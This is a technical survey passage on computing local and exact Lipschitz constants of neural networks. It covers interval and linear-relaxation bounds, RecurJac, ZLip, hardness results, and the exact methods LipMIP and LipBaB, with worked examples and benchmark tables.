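LipSDP and most of the bounds before it let every activation's slope vary over its full range, because nearly every neuron can be on or off when all inputs are allowed. Within a small region, many neurons cannot switch, so their slopes are fixed. The methods below find which slopes can occur in the region and bound the Jacobian over only those slopes. They need no semidefinite solver and often take only seconds.

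### Two passes through the network

With one-variable activations, the Jacobian is a product of fixed weight matrices and diagonal matrices of slopes, so only the slopes vary over the region. A forward pass finds lower and upper bounds on each neuron's input over the region, which determine the neuron's smallest and largest slope. A backward pass then starts at the last weight matrix and multiplies by slopes and weights one layer at a time, keeping lower and upper bounds on every entry. If M contains the largest absolute value that these bounds allow for each entry of the Jacobian, the norm of M is a certified bound on the Lipschitz constant over any convex region, such as a box or a ball.

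The simplest way to carry out both passes is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number with a range. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), the neurons' inputs lie in [−2, 2] and [−1, 1] when x is in [−1, 1]. Both ranges contain 0, so the slopes s₁ and s₂ can each be anything from 0 to 1. The Jacobian is 2s₁ − s₂, which lies between −1 and 2, so the bound is 2. When x is in [0.1, 1], the inputs lie in [0.2, 2] and [0.1, 1], so both neurons are always on. The Jacobian is 2 − 1 = 1, so the bound equals the true constant.

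The forward pass uses the biases and the signs of the values, which the product bound and LipSDP do not use. In the dead-neuron example, y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), interval arithmetic gives y ≥ 0, so z is always 0 and the bound is 0, which is exact.

### Linear relaxations of activations

Interval arithmetic loses accuracy because it treats quantities that depend on the same input as independent. For x in [−1, 1], it bounds 2x − x by [−3, 3], although the true range is [−1, 1]. These errors accumulate in a deep network, and neurons that never switch over the region can appear to switch.

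A linear relaxation reduces this loss by placing one line below the activation and one above. The lines still depend on the activation's input, so later terms can cancel. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) builds the method CROWN on this idea.

For a ReLU whose input z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. If the range of z doesn't contain 0, ReLU is linear on it and needs no relaxation.

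CROWN bounds an output by working backwards through the network and replacing each activation with one of its two bounding lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line where the activation has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the network's input, and its maximum over a ball is its value at the centre plus the radius times the dual norm of its coefficients.

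For the running example on [−1, 1], the upper line gives ReLU(2x) ≤ x + 1, and the lower line with slope 1 gives ReLU(x) ≥ x. Subtracting gives f(x) ≤ 1. For the lower bound, ReLU(2x) ≥ x/2 and ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, so f(x) ≥ −1/2. The resulting range is [−1/2, 1], compared with [−1, 2] from interval arithmetic and a true range of [0, 1]. This calculation uses the best lower slopes, and other valid slopes can give a wider range.

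The same calculation bounds the input of any hidden neuron. The lines for a layer depend on the ranges of its inputs, so CROWN still has to process the layers from first to last.

S-shaped activations such as tanh and sigmoid curve upwards to the left of 0 and downwards to the right. On a range of positive inputs, the line joining the two ends of the graph lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. On a range of negative inputs, the reverse is true. If the range contains 0, a line above the curve can be drawn from the left end of the graph to touch the curve at a point to the right of 0. If that point is outside the range, the line joining the ends works instead. The line below the curve is drawn the same way, from the right end to a point to the left of 0.

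For tanh on [1, 2], the lower line is 0.762 + 0.202(x − 1), and the upper line is the tangent at x = 1.5, 0.905 + 0.181(x − 1.5). They are never more than 0.06 apart. On [−1, 2], the upper line touches the curve at x ≈ 0.46 and has slope 0.82. At x = 2 it is 0.72 above tanh.

### Bounding a function is not bounding its slope

A relaxation bounds an activation's value but not its derivative. In the running example, the final upper and lower bounds on f are the constants 1 and −1/2, which have slope 0, yet f has slope 1 for positive inputs. The two lines that bound tanh on [1, 2] have slopes of 0.20 and 0.18, while the slope of tanh itself falls from 0.42 to 0.07. Using the steeper line's slope as a Lipschitz constant would give less than half the true value. Output bounds don't bound the slope either. The function 0.01 · sin(1000x) stays within [−0.01, 0.01], but its slope reaches 10.

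Linear relaxations of the activations are therefore used only in the forward pass, and the backward pass requires a separate range for each activation's derivative. This range is easy to find for tanh and sigmoid, because their slope is largest at the point in the input range closest to 0 and smallest at the point furthest from 0.

### Fast-Lip and RecurJac

Fast-Lip, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues published in 2018 separately from CLEVER, bounds the Jacobian of a ReLU network layer by layer. In *RecurJac*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018) report that Fast-Lip's bounds quickly weaken as networks get deeper, and that they certify useful robustness only for networks with fewer than four layers. Their own method, RecurJac, partly reduces this weakening.

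We can see how the loss arises by feeding the running example into another neuron, which gives g(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 1/2), on [0.1, 1]. The two inner neurons are always on, but the outer one can be on or off, so its slope s lies between 0 and 1. The derivatives of g with respect to the outputs of the inner neurons are s and −s, with ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. Multiplying these ranges by the first-layer weights, 2 and 1, and adding gives [−1, 2]. The bound is therefore 2, although the true constant is 1, because interval arithmetic treats the two copies of s as independent.

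RecurJac uses the fact that the first derivative is never negative and the second is never positive. The sign of such a derivative determines which slope in the layer before it gives the largest or smallest result. RecurJac fixes that slope and multiplies the two surrounding weight matrices, which leaves the Jacobian of a shallower network. In the example, the merged weight is 2 − 1 = 1. The Jacobian is then s, which lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is exact. RecurJac repeats this step through the layers and uses intervals only for derivatives whose sign is unknown.

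On a network with H layers, RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier with up to 2,048 neurons per layer, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one CPU core and Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds. RecurJac's local bounds were up to two orders of magnitude smaller. A version of RecurJac that multiplies from the input towards the output sometimes gave slightly tighter bounds, but it took an hour on the same network because it repeats the calculation for every input instead of every output.

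### Linear relaxations in the backward pass

In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) replace RecurJac's remaining intervals with linear relaxations. They treat the calculation of the Jacobian's norm as an extension of the network and apply backward substitution, as in CROWN, to the extended network.

The main difficulty is multiplying a derivative J by an activation's slope s, since both depend on the input. Suppose J lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and s is anywhere between 0 and 1. Then sJ is at most max(J, 0) and at least min(J, 0). These two limits are ReLU functions of J or mirror images of them, so straight lines can bound them:

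−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ sJ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For L = −1 and U = 1, the lower and upper lines are (J − 1)/2 and (J + 1)/2. RecurJac uses the constants −1 and 1, which enclose twice the area. Because the lines depend on J, the substitution can also continue into the next layer of the backward pass.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid pair of lines is tighter for a single ReLU. The theorem doesn't guarantee a tighter bound for the whole network, and their own results include an exception. On a two-layer network with an exact constant of 15.42, RecurJac's bound was 15.45 and theirs was 16.00. On larger networks, their bounds were much smaller. These are averages over 100 test images:

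| Network | Data | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 dense layers | MNIST | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| 2 convolutional, 2 dense | MNIST | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| 2 convolutional, 2 dense | CIFAR-10 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 s |
| 4 convolutional, 2 dense | CIFAR-10 | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| 4 convolutional, 2 dense | TinyImageNet | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 s |

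RecurJac's original program was too limited for the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, so Shi and colleagues wrote their own version to compute the RecurJac values for them. The true constants of these networks are unknown.

Branching can tighten the bounds further. It picks a ReLU that might switch and bounds the Jacobian twice, once with that ReLU off and once with it on. The larger of the two results is a valid bound. The program then keeps splitting the case with the loosest bound until time runs out. On the dense MNIST network, this lowered the average bound from 688 to 397 in 52 seconds. On the convolutional one, a minute of branching only lowered it from 5,473 to 5,459. The dense network has 40 hidden neurons and the convolutional network has almost 9,000, so a minute of branching fixes only a small share of the convolutional network's neurons as on or off.

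Branching on neurons doesn't help with the running example. As Shi and colleagues describe it, splitting one neuron leaves the ranges of the others unchanged. Splitting both neurons therefore produces a case with the first on and the second off, and the bound stays at 2 even though no input leads to that case. Splitting the input interval [−1, 1] at 0 instead gives bounds of 0 and 1 on the two halves, so the overall bound is 1, which is exact.

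Because these methods bound each entry of the Jacobian, they can also prove that an entry keeps the same sign throughout a region. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict high income from census data and varied one feature at a time. For 98 of 100 people, their method proved that the predicted score rises with weekly working hours over the whole range in the data, while RecurJac proved this for 95. Zhang and colleagues used the signs that RecurJac established to find regions around MNIST images where the gradient of a class score is never zero. These regions were smaller for deeper networks.

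### Zonotopes

A network that generates images has thousands of outputs, and bounding every entry of its Jacobian separately is slow and gives loose bounds. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) instead bounds the vectors J(x)ᵀu, where u ranges over the unit ball of the norm dual to the output norm. The largest norm of these vectors is the Lipschitz constant. Backpropagation computes such a vector without building the Jacobian, and the paper's method, ZLip, does the same for sets of vectors.

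The sets are zonotopes, each consisting of all points c + Ey, where c is a fixed centre, E is a fixed matrix and every entry of y lies between −1 and 1. A box is the special case in which E is diagonal. An affine operation turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope, but it generally turns a box into a tilted shape that has to be enclosed in a larger box. Activations still introduce errors, because ZLip encloses the activation between two parallel lines and adds an entry to y to account for the distance between them. For tanh on [1, 2], the vertical distance between the lines is at least 0.043.

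In the running example on [−1, 1], u is a single number between −1 and 1. Passing it back through the last layer gives (u, −u). Each entry then meets an unknown slope between 0 and 1, which turns the vector into

(u/2 + e₁/2, −u/2 + e₂/2),

where e₁ and e₂ vary independently between −1 and 1. Multiplying by the first-layer weights gives 2(u/2 + e₁/2) + (−u/2 + e₂/2) = u/2 + e₁ + e₂/2, so the bound is 2. A box would lose the link between u and −u, and its bound would be 3.

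ZLip bounds a product sJ between parallel lines, which makes its bound looser than that of Shi and colleagues. If J lies between −1 and 3, the vertical gap between ZLip's lines is 3 everywhere, while the gap between Shi and colleagues' lines grows from 1 at J = −1 to 3 at J = 3. Interval bounds leave a gap of 4.

Jordan and Dimakis measure the input in the ℓ∞ norm and the output in ℓ1. Since the ℓ1 norm of a vector is at least as large as its other ℓp norms, their bound also holds when the output is measured in any of those norms. Finding the largest ℓ1 norm in a zonotope is NP-hard, so they relax this last step to a linear program that can be solved in time proportional to the size of E.

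They tested ZLip on two kinds of image generator: variational autoencoders (VAEs) and a generative adversarial network called DCGAN. The table gives average bounds for MNIST generators on boxes that extend 0.05 to either side of an input:

| Generator | ZLip | Time | Fast-Lip | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VAE | 681 | 0.8 s | 6,300 | 0.002 s |
| Large VAE | 6,560 | 1.4 s | 57.1 million | 0.004 s |
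| Convolutional VAE | 875 | 1.4 s | 35,800 | 0.003 s |
| VAE with tanh | 3,550 | 2.2 s | 79,600 | 0.003 s |
| DCGAN | 434,000 | 3.5 s | 22.4 million | 0.006 s |

Jordan and Dimakis attribute the gap to the errors that intervals add at affine layers. But some of ZLip's bounds are still too large to be informative. Opposite corners of the box are 0.1 apart, so the DCGAN bound allows the pixel values to change by a total of 43,400. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 784.

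On small classifiers with two inputs and 100 ReLUs per layer, ZLip gave the tightest certified bounds in the comparison for up to eight hidden layers. With nine hidden layers, LipSDP gave a tighter bound but took about a thousand times longer.

A program based on the paper needs one correction, because the paper's formula for the largest slope of tanh or sigmoid is wrong when the range contains 0. ECLipsE-Gen-Local's formula has the same mistake, but RecurJac's rules treat that case separately.

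### Dual numbers

A dual number a + bε contains a value a and a derivative b. Applying a function φ to it gives φ(a) + φ′(a)bε, so a program that applies each operation to dual numbers computes the output and its derivative in a single forward pass (*Extracting Exact Lie Derivatives Without Backpropagation*, 2026).

Replacing a and b with intervals gives a method for bounding derivatives. In the running example, the input x lies in [−1, 1] and has derivative 1. ReLU(2x) then has values and derivatives in [0, 2], and ReLU(x) has both in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives [−1, 2] for both the output and its derivative, so the bound is again 2. Dual numbers can also handle products of computed values, because they contain both the values and the derivatives that the product rule needs.

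Laurel, Yang and colleagues developed a method for bounding Clarke Jacobians in *A dual number abstraction for static analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (2022). According to Shi and colleagues, it handles non-smooth changes to the input that a single number controls. One example is brightening an image and capping its pixel values at 1. Each pass gives the derivative with respect to one number, so the full Jacobian of a network with 784 inputs would take 784 passes.

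### Activations, layers and norms

| Method | Activations | Layers | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lip | ReLU, with a simple extension to leaky ReLU | affine | ℓp |
| RecurJac | one-variable, slopes between 0 and a finite maximum | affine, max pooling | ℓp, the same for input and output |
| ZLip | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, absolute value | dense, convolutional | ℓ∞ for the input, any ℓp for the output |
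| Shi and colleagues | one-variable, with a known slope range | affine, including convolutions in their original form | ℓ∞ for both |

RecurJac excludes GELU and SiLU because its sign rules require slopes that are never negative. The relaxation of Shi and colleagues extends to both activations, although their experiments use only ReLU. If a slope s lies between l and u, then sJ is at most max(lJ, uJ), whatever the signs of l and u. This bound is convex in J, so the line joining its values at the ends of J's range never falls below it within that range.

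For max pooling, Zhang and colleagues write max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) and apply the formula repeatedly for larger windows. The last two terms add up to b, but a method that lets their slopes vary independently allows a slope of up to 2 with respect to b, while the true slope can't exceed 1. If the pooling follows a ReLU layer, b is never negative and this overestimate disappears.

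Bounds on separate entries suit the ℓ∞ norm better than the Euclidean norm. For the Euclidean norm, RecurJac takes the norm of M, which contains only absolute values. The result can be too large even if every entry of the Jacobian is known exactly, because taking absolute values can raise a matrix's spectral norm. Shi and colleagues therefore restrict their method to ℓ∞ and warn that Euclidean bounds could be much looser.

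### Why the bounds loosen on large regions

Shi and colleagues bounded one network with 16 inputs on boxes of different sizes. The exact values come from the method that Jordan and Dimakis published in 2020, which did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the two larger boxes:

| Radius of the box | Exact | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | With branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
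| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | unknown | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | unknown | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

On the smallest box, all the bounds agree with the exact constant to two decimals. Doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 more than triples RecurJac's bound. On a larger region, more neurons can actually switch. The lines bounding each activation also move further apart, which widens the ranges in later layers and makes still more neurons appear uncertain. The backward pass then lets each uncertain slope vary independently, so it allows combinations of slopes that no input produces.

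This growth stops once every neuron is uncertain, and RecurJac's bound then holds for all inputs. But by then a global method may give a smaller bound. In the same experiment, LipSDP's bound was 27.27 at every radius, even though converting it from the Euclidean norm to ℓ∞ had multiplied it by 4. At radius 0.2, every other bound was larger. All these bounds are valid, so one can compute several and keep the smallest. ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the 2025 method of Xu and Sivaranjani, combines the approaches by using local slope ranges inside semidefinite programs.

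The comparison also lists a product bound of 33.02, about half of RecurJac's value at radius 0.2. The listed product probably uses a different norm, because in the ℓ∞ norm it can't be smaller than RecurJac's bound when slopes are between 0 and 1. RecurJac's bound then never exceeds Pintore and Després's K₃, which adds up the absolute weights along every path, and K₃ never exceeds the product.

The bounds loosen with depth, as they do with radius. For networks with 32 neurons per layer and a radius of 0.1, the exact constant with four layers was 12.32. RecurJac gave a bound of 13.95, and Shi and colleagues' method, with branching, gave 12.36. With eight layers, the bounds were 195 from RecurJac, 49 from LipSDP and 30 from Shi and colleagues' method. Shi and colleagues say their method still has difficulty with residual networks that have tens of convolutional layers.

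## Exact constants for piecewise-linear networks

Most of the bounds so far are loose because they allow combinations of slopes that no input produces. Exact methods include only the combinations that occur. They apply to piecewise-linear networks, which are continuous and affine on each of finitely many polyhedra (regions with flat faces). The Lipschitz constant of such a network is the largest operator norm among its affine pieces. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with network size, and published experiments with exact methods mostly use networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

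### The largest norm among the pieces

Suppose that f(x) = Tᵢx + tᵢ on piece i. On a convex domain,

L = max ‖Tᵢ‖,

where the maximum covers every piece that has positive volume inside the domain.

Let M be this maximum. To show that L is at most M, take any two points x and y. The faces of the polyhedra cut the segment from x to y into finitely many parts, each inside one piece. Along a part of length h, the output moves by at most Mh. Because f is continuous, the movements along the parts add up to f(y) − f(x), and the lengths add up to ‖x − y‖, so the output moves by at most M‖x − y‖. To show that L is at least M, choose the piece whose Tᵢ has the largest norm. This piece has positive volume, so it contains a small ball. A step inside that ball in the direction that Tᵢ stretches most moves the output by exactly M times the length of the step.

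Splittgerber derives the same theorem from the Clarke Jacobian. The direct proof requires f to be continuous, because if f jumped where two pieces meet, its changes along the parts would not add up to f(y) − f(x).

The running example, f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), has two linear pieces. For x ≤ 0 both neurons are off and the slope is 0. For x ≥ 0 both are on and the slope is 2 − 1 = 1, so the Lipschitz constant over all inputs is 1. LipSDP and the other global methods could not certify a bound below 2 because they allow the first neuron to be on while the second is off. That combination is possible only at x = 0, a single point with no volume, so it does not affect the exact constant.

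### Operations that keep a network piecewise linear

Affine operations are piecewise linear with a single piece. If f and g are piecewise linear, intersecting their polyhedra gives regions on which both are affine, so f + g is piecewise linear. Cutting each of these regions along the plane f = g shows that max(f, g) and min(f, g) are piecewise linear too. The composition g(f(x)) is also piecewise linear, which follows from cutting each piece of f along the boundaries of g's pieces. These boundaries are flat in the input space because f is affine on each piece.

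These rules cover many common layers:

- convolutions, average pooling, and batch normalisation at inference, which are affine
- residual connections, which add two branches
- ReLU, leaky ReLU, the absolute value and max pooling
- sorting activations such as MaxMin and GroupSort, since repeated maxima and minima can sort any list
- learned linear splines, which are one-variable activations made of straight segments

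*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) also lists hard tanh, which clips its input to between −1 and 1, and maxout, which returns the largest of several affine functions. Its table of activations includes a threshold unit that is constant except for a jump from 0 to 1. Because this unit isn't continuous, it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Other operations curve, so no finite set of affine pieces reproduces them:

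| Operation | Why it is not piecewise linear |
|---|---|
| Tanh, sigmoid, softplus, ELU, GELU, SiLU | the slope changes gradually over at least part of the range |
| Softmax | it contains exponentials and a division |
| Product of computed values | even x · x = x² is not affine on any interval |
| Quotient of computed values | 1/x is not affine on any interval |

Replacing a curved activation with a piecewise-linear spline can lower the network's exact constant, so the constant computed with the spline may not bound that of the original network. For example, joining the points of tanh at −1, 0 and 1 with straight lines gives a function with slope 0.76 on [−1, 1], while tanh has slope 1 at 0. If the only curved part is a softmax at the very end, one can compute the exact constant of everything before it and multiply by 1/2, the Euclidean constant of softmax. This gives a certified bound, though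 usually not the exact constant.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

A layer of d ReLUs splits its own input space into 2^d pieces, one for each on/off combination of its neurons. Depth can also multiply the pieces. The function 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 on [0, ½] and falls back to 0 on [½, 1]. Applying it 20 times in a row takes 40 neurons and gives more than a million pieces.

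In this example every piece has slope 2²⁰ or −2²⁰, so any one of them gives the maximum, however many pieces there are. Finding the maximum is harder in general. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that it is NP-hard to decide whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with two weight matrices is at most a given number, for the Euclidean norm. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore decide this for every such network unless P = NP.

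Their proof starts from minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, a known NP-hard problem. The connection is easiest to see in a network wᵀReLU(Wx) with a square, invertible matrix W, because every on/off combination of neurons then occurs for some input. If the vector s has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(w)s. Its squared length is a convex quadratic function of s, so finding the Lipschitz constant means maximising this function over the corners of a hypercube. In these networks the constant equals K, the largest norm the Jacobian could have if all slopes varied freely, so computing K is also NP-hard.

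Jordan and Dimakis proved that even approximating the constant is hard for ReLU networks with d inputs and one output, with the input measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, that the logic problem 3SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time. Under this assumption, for any c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the constant to within a factor of order d^(1−c).

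The proof turns a graph into a network. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge, and even approximating the size of the largest one is very hard. The network has one input per vertex, which it clips to between −1 and 1, and one neuron per vertex, which switches on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and its neighbours' inputs are all close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices' neurons can't both be on, so the neurons that are on always form an independent set. The weights are scaled so that each of these neurons adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and some input makes every neuron in a largest independent set add exactly 1. The network's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm is therefore the size of the largest independent set, which is 1 for a triangle and 100 for a star with 100 outer vertices.

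Jordan and Dimakis also say that d is the size of the network's description. Their proof supports the result only when d is the number of inputs, because the network needs weights for every edge of the graph, and a graph with d vertices can have about d²/2 edges.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves a stronger result: with three weight matrices, approximating the constant to within any factor is NP-hard in every ℓp norm. This follows from Froese and colleagues' earlier result that deciding whether a ReLU network g with two weight matrices ever has a positive output is NP-hard. If g(0) = 0, the network ReLU(g(x)) has constant 0 when g is never positive, and a positive constant otherwise. An approximation to within any factor would have to be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether g is ever positive.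 Unless P equals NP, every polynomial-time certified bound is therefore arbitrarily loose on some networks.

The problem is easier with one hidden layer and few inputs. A layer of n neurons with d inputs produces at most about n^d pieces, so checking all of them takes polynomial time for any fixed d. But the 2025 paper also proves that, under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time must grow at least linearly with d.

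### LipMIP: on and off as whole numbers

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, formulates the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. These programs are also NP-hard in general, but solvers often finish much faster than in the worst case.

For each ReLU, LipMIP uses a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the condition is

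l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua.

Setting a = 1 forces z to be at least 0, and setting a = 0 forces it to be at most 0.

Backpropagation then multiplies a derivative J by the neuron's slope, which is a. This is a product of two computed values, but one of them can only be 0 or 1, so linear inequalities can describe it exactly. If J lies between L ≤ 0 and U ≥ 0, then v = Ja is equivalent to

La ≤ v ≤ Ua and J − U(1 − a) ≤ v ≤ J − L(1 − a).

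The first pair of inequalities gives v = 0 when a = 0, and the second pair gives v = J when a = 1. The ReLU's output is the product za, so the same inequalities describe it too. They can't describe a product of two continuous variables.

All these inequalities need finite bounds on z and J, so LipMIP works only on a bounded region. It finds the bounds with interval arithmetic, as Fast-Lip does.

A program should use the condition on z given above, not the one printed in Jordan and Dimakis's appendix, which is z ≥ (a − 1)u and z ≤ a(1 − l) − 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the printed version rules out z = −0.5 for both values of a. It therefore excludes some real inputs, so the computed constant could be below the true one.

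**Norms.** The program must also express the gradient's norm through linear inequalities. This norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries if the input is measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and the largest absolute value if the input is measured in ℓ1. Both are piecewise linear, since |g| = ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) and max(g, h) = g + ReLU(h − g). The Euclidean norm contains squares, so a mixed-integer linear program can't express it exactly.

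For networks with several outputs, LipMIP adds a vector of variables that weights the outputs. The output norm can then be any norm whose dual unit ball can be described by linear inequalities, with integer variables if needed. Jordan and Dimakis call these "linear" norms. *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* (2024) also allows quadratic constraints. It gives lower and upper bounds and states conditions under which they equal the exact constant.

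LipMIP's proof of exactness also assumes that the boundaries at which neurons switch are in general position, which means that no two coincide and, in a network with d inputs, no point lies on more than d of them. Nearly all choices of weights satisfy this condition, but the running example doesn't, because it has one input and both neurons switch at x = 0. On any interval around 0, LipMIP therefore returns 2 for the example, as the exact encoding of Chen and colleagues does. For ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 0.1), LipMIP returns the correct value, 1. It still gives a certified bound for networks that aren't in general position.

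Jordan and Dimakis also tested LipLP, a faster version that allows a to be any number between 0 and 1. It gives an upper bound because allowing fractions only adds possibilities to the maximisation. For ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x + 0.1) on [−1, 1], this raises the computed maximum derivative from 1 to 1.91. Most solvers can also be stopped early and still give a valid upper bound.

They compared several certified bounds with the exact constant on two kinds of small ReLU network. One has 60 hidden neurons and tells the digits 1 and 7 apart, and the other has 70 hidden neurons and 10 inputs. The table gives each bound as a multiple of the exact constant:

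| Method | Digits 1 and 7 | Time | Synthetic data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| LipLP | 1.39 | 0.2 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
| Fast-Lip | 1.63 | 0.002 s | 4.88 | 0.001 s |
| LipSDP | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| Product of norms | 3.13 | under 0.001 s | 10.97 | under 0.001 s |

The standard deviation of LipMIP's running times was about as large as their average. LipSDP was at a disadvantage on the digits because its bound holds for all inputs and uses the Euclidean norm, while the exact constant was for a small box of inputs and a different norm. On the synthetic data, the box was larger and LipSDP gave the tightest upper bound.

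Exact values also let researchers measure how training changes the constant. On one synthetic dataset, Jordan and Dimakis found that the constant grew during training, as did the errors of the other methods. Penalising the squares of the weights, which people often expect to make a network smoother, gave a larger constant than no penalty. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors, lowered the constant more than any other technique they tried.

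### LipBaB: splitting the input space

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses branch and bound, a search that repeatedly splits the input region and bounds the Lipschitz constant on each part. The method computes an ordinary matrix norm at each step, so it works for any ℓp norm. For norms other than ℓ1, Euclidean and ℓ∞, the matrix norm can be hard to compute if the network has several outputs.

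LipBaB first uses symbolic propagation to find which neurons can switch. It writes each neuron's input as a linear expression in the network's inputs and computes the range of that expression. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is decided, and its output is the same expression or 0, respectively. Otherwise the neuron is undecided, and LipBaB introduces a new variable v for its output. Later layers can still cancel terms in v, which plain interval arithmetic can't do.

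The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the region with the largest upper bound, and pick an undecided neuron in the first layer that has one. All earlier layers are decided on this region, so the neuron's input is an affine function of the network's input.
2. Split the region in two, where this function is positive and where it is negative.
3. On each part, use linear programming to check which other neurons are now decided.
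4. Bound the Jacobian on each part with interval arithmetic, letting the slopes of undecided neurons vary between 0 and 1. If every neuron is decided, the part lies inside a single piece and the norm is exact.

At any point in the search, the largest upper bound among the remaining regions is a certified upper bound for the whole domain, and the largest exact norm found so far is a lower bound. A user can therefore stop once the two are within a chosen factor of each other, or continue until they are equal, which gives the exact constant. On a domain with p pieces, the search creates at most 2p − 1 regions, counting the original domain, and usually far fewer.

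On the running example, LipBaB starts with both neurons undecided and an upper bound of 2. Splitting at the first neuron's boundary gives the regions x > 0 and x < 0. The second neuron is on throughout the first region and off throughout the second, so the exact norms are 1 and 0. The search ends with the correct constant, 1, after creating three regions. Shi and colleagues' branching couldn't find this value by splitting neurons, because it doesn't use one neuron's state to determine another's.

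Bhowmick and colleagues tested LipBaB on boxes with sides of length 1 for a network trained on the Iris flower data, and 0.1 for networks trained on synthetic data. These are the results for the Euclidean norm:

| Layer sizes | First bound | Bound when stopped within a factor of 2 | Time | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 8.81 | 7.10 | 0.07 s | 6.77 | 0.09 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 13.02 | 10.66 | 0.16 s | 9.53 | 0.28 s |
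| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 101.9 | 55.97 | 1.8 s | 40.06 | 3.4 s |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 139.8 | 30.68 | 19 s | 19.46 | 79 s |

On the largest network, the first bound was seven times the exact constant. Stopping early gave a bound 1.6 times the exact constant and took a quarter of the time of the exact computation.

The proof relies on strict inequalities, which exclude the boundaries between pieces, but linear-programming solvers allow small violations. Bhowmick and colleagues warn that their solver may in rare cases accept a region that doesn't exist, and LipBaB may then return a value above the true constant.

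### ExLipBaB: more than two states per neuron

Splittgerber's ExLipBaB extends this search to any continuous piecewise-linear activation. It splits a region along the boundaries between the activation's linear pieces, rather than by whether a ReLU is on or off. A spline with k segments gives up to k parts, and GroupSort gives one part for each possible order of the values in a group. That means two parts for MaxMin, 24 for a group of four, and 40,320 for a group of eight. Each split applies to only one neuron or group, so the program never has to list every combination for the whole layer.

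Splittgerber first checked the program on the four ReLU networks of Bhowmick and colleagues and obtained the same constants to more than ten decimals. He then trained networks on three public datasets and computed their global Euclidean constants. In this table, "LipSDP" stands for the original method on ReLU networks and for Pauli and colleagues' extension on MaxMin networks:

| Data and layer sizes | Activation | Product | LipSDP | First bound | Exact constant | Time for exact |
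|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone: 9, 16, 16, 1 | ReLU | 14.27 | 11.22 | 15.22 | 11.21 | 21 s |
| Abalone: 9, 16, 16, 1 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 8.92 | 4.49 | 6 min |
| Wine: 11, 12, 12, 1 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 4.78 | 1.74 | 37 s |
| Wine: 11, 12, 12, 1 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 11.09 | 2.79 | 2.4 s |
| Wine: 11, 24, 24, 1 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 25.3 | 4.23 | 6 min |
| Bike sharing: 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | ReLU | 30,848 | 5,895 | 20,846 | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |
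| Bike sharing: 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | MaxMin | 13,145 | 9,946 | 58,484 | unknown | over 24 hours |

The semidefinite bound for MaxMin was within 3 per cent of the exact constant on the small wine network but almost twice the exact constant on the abalone network. The two smallest MaxMin networks have 24 and 32 hidden neurons, yet the running time for one was 150 times as long as for the other. Splittgerber suggests that the complexity of the data affects running time more than the size of the network does, because more complex data probably leads to more linear pieces.

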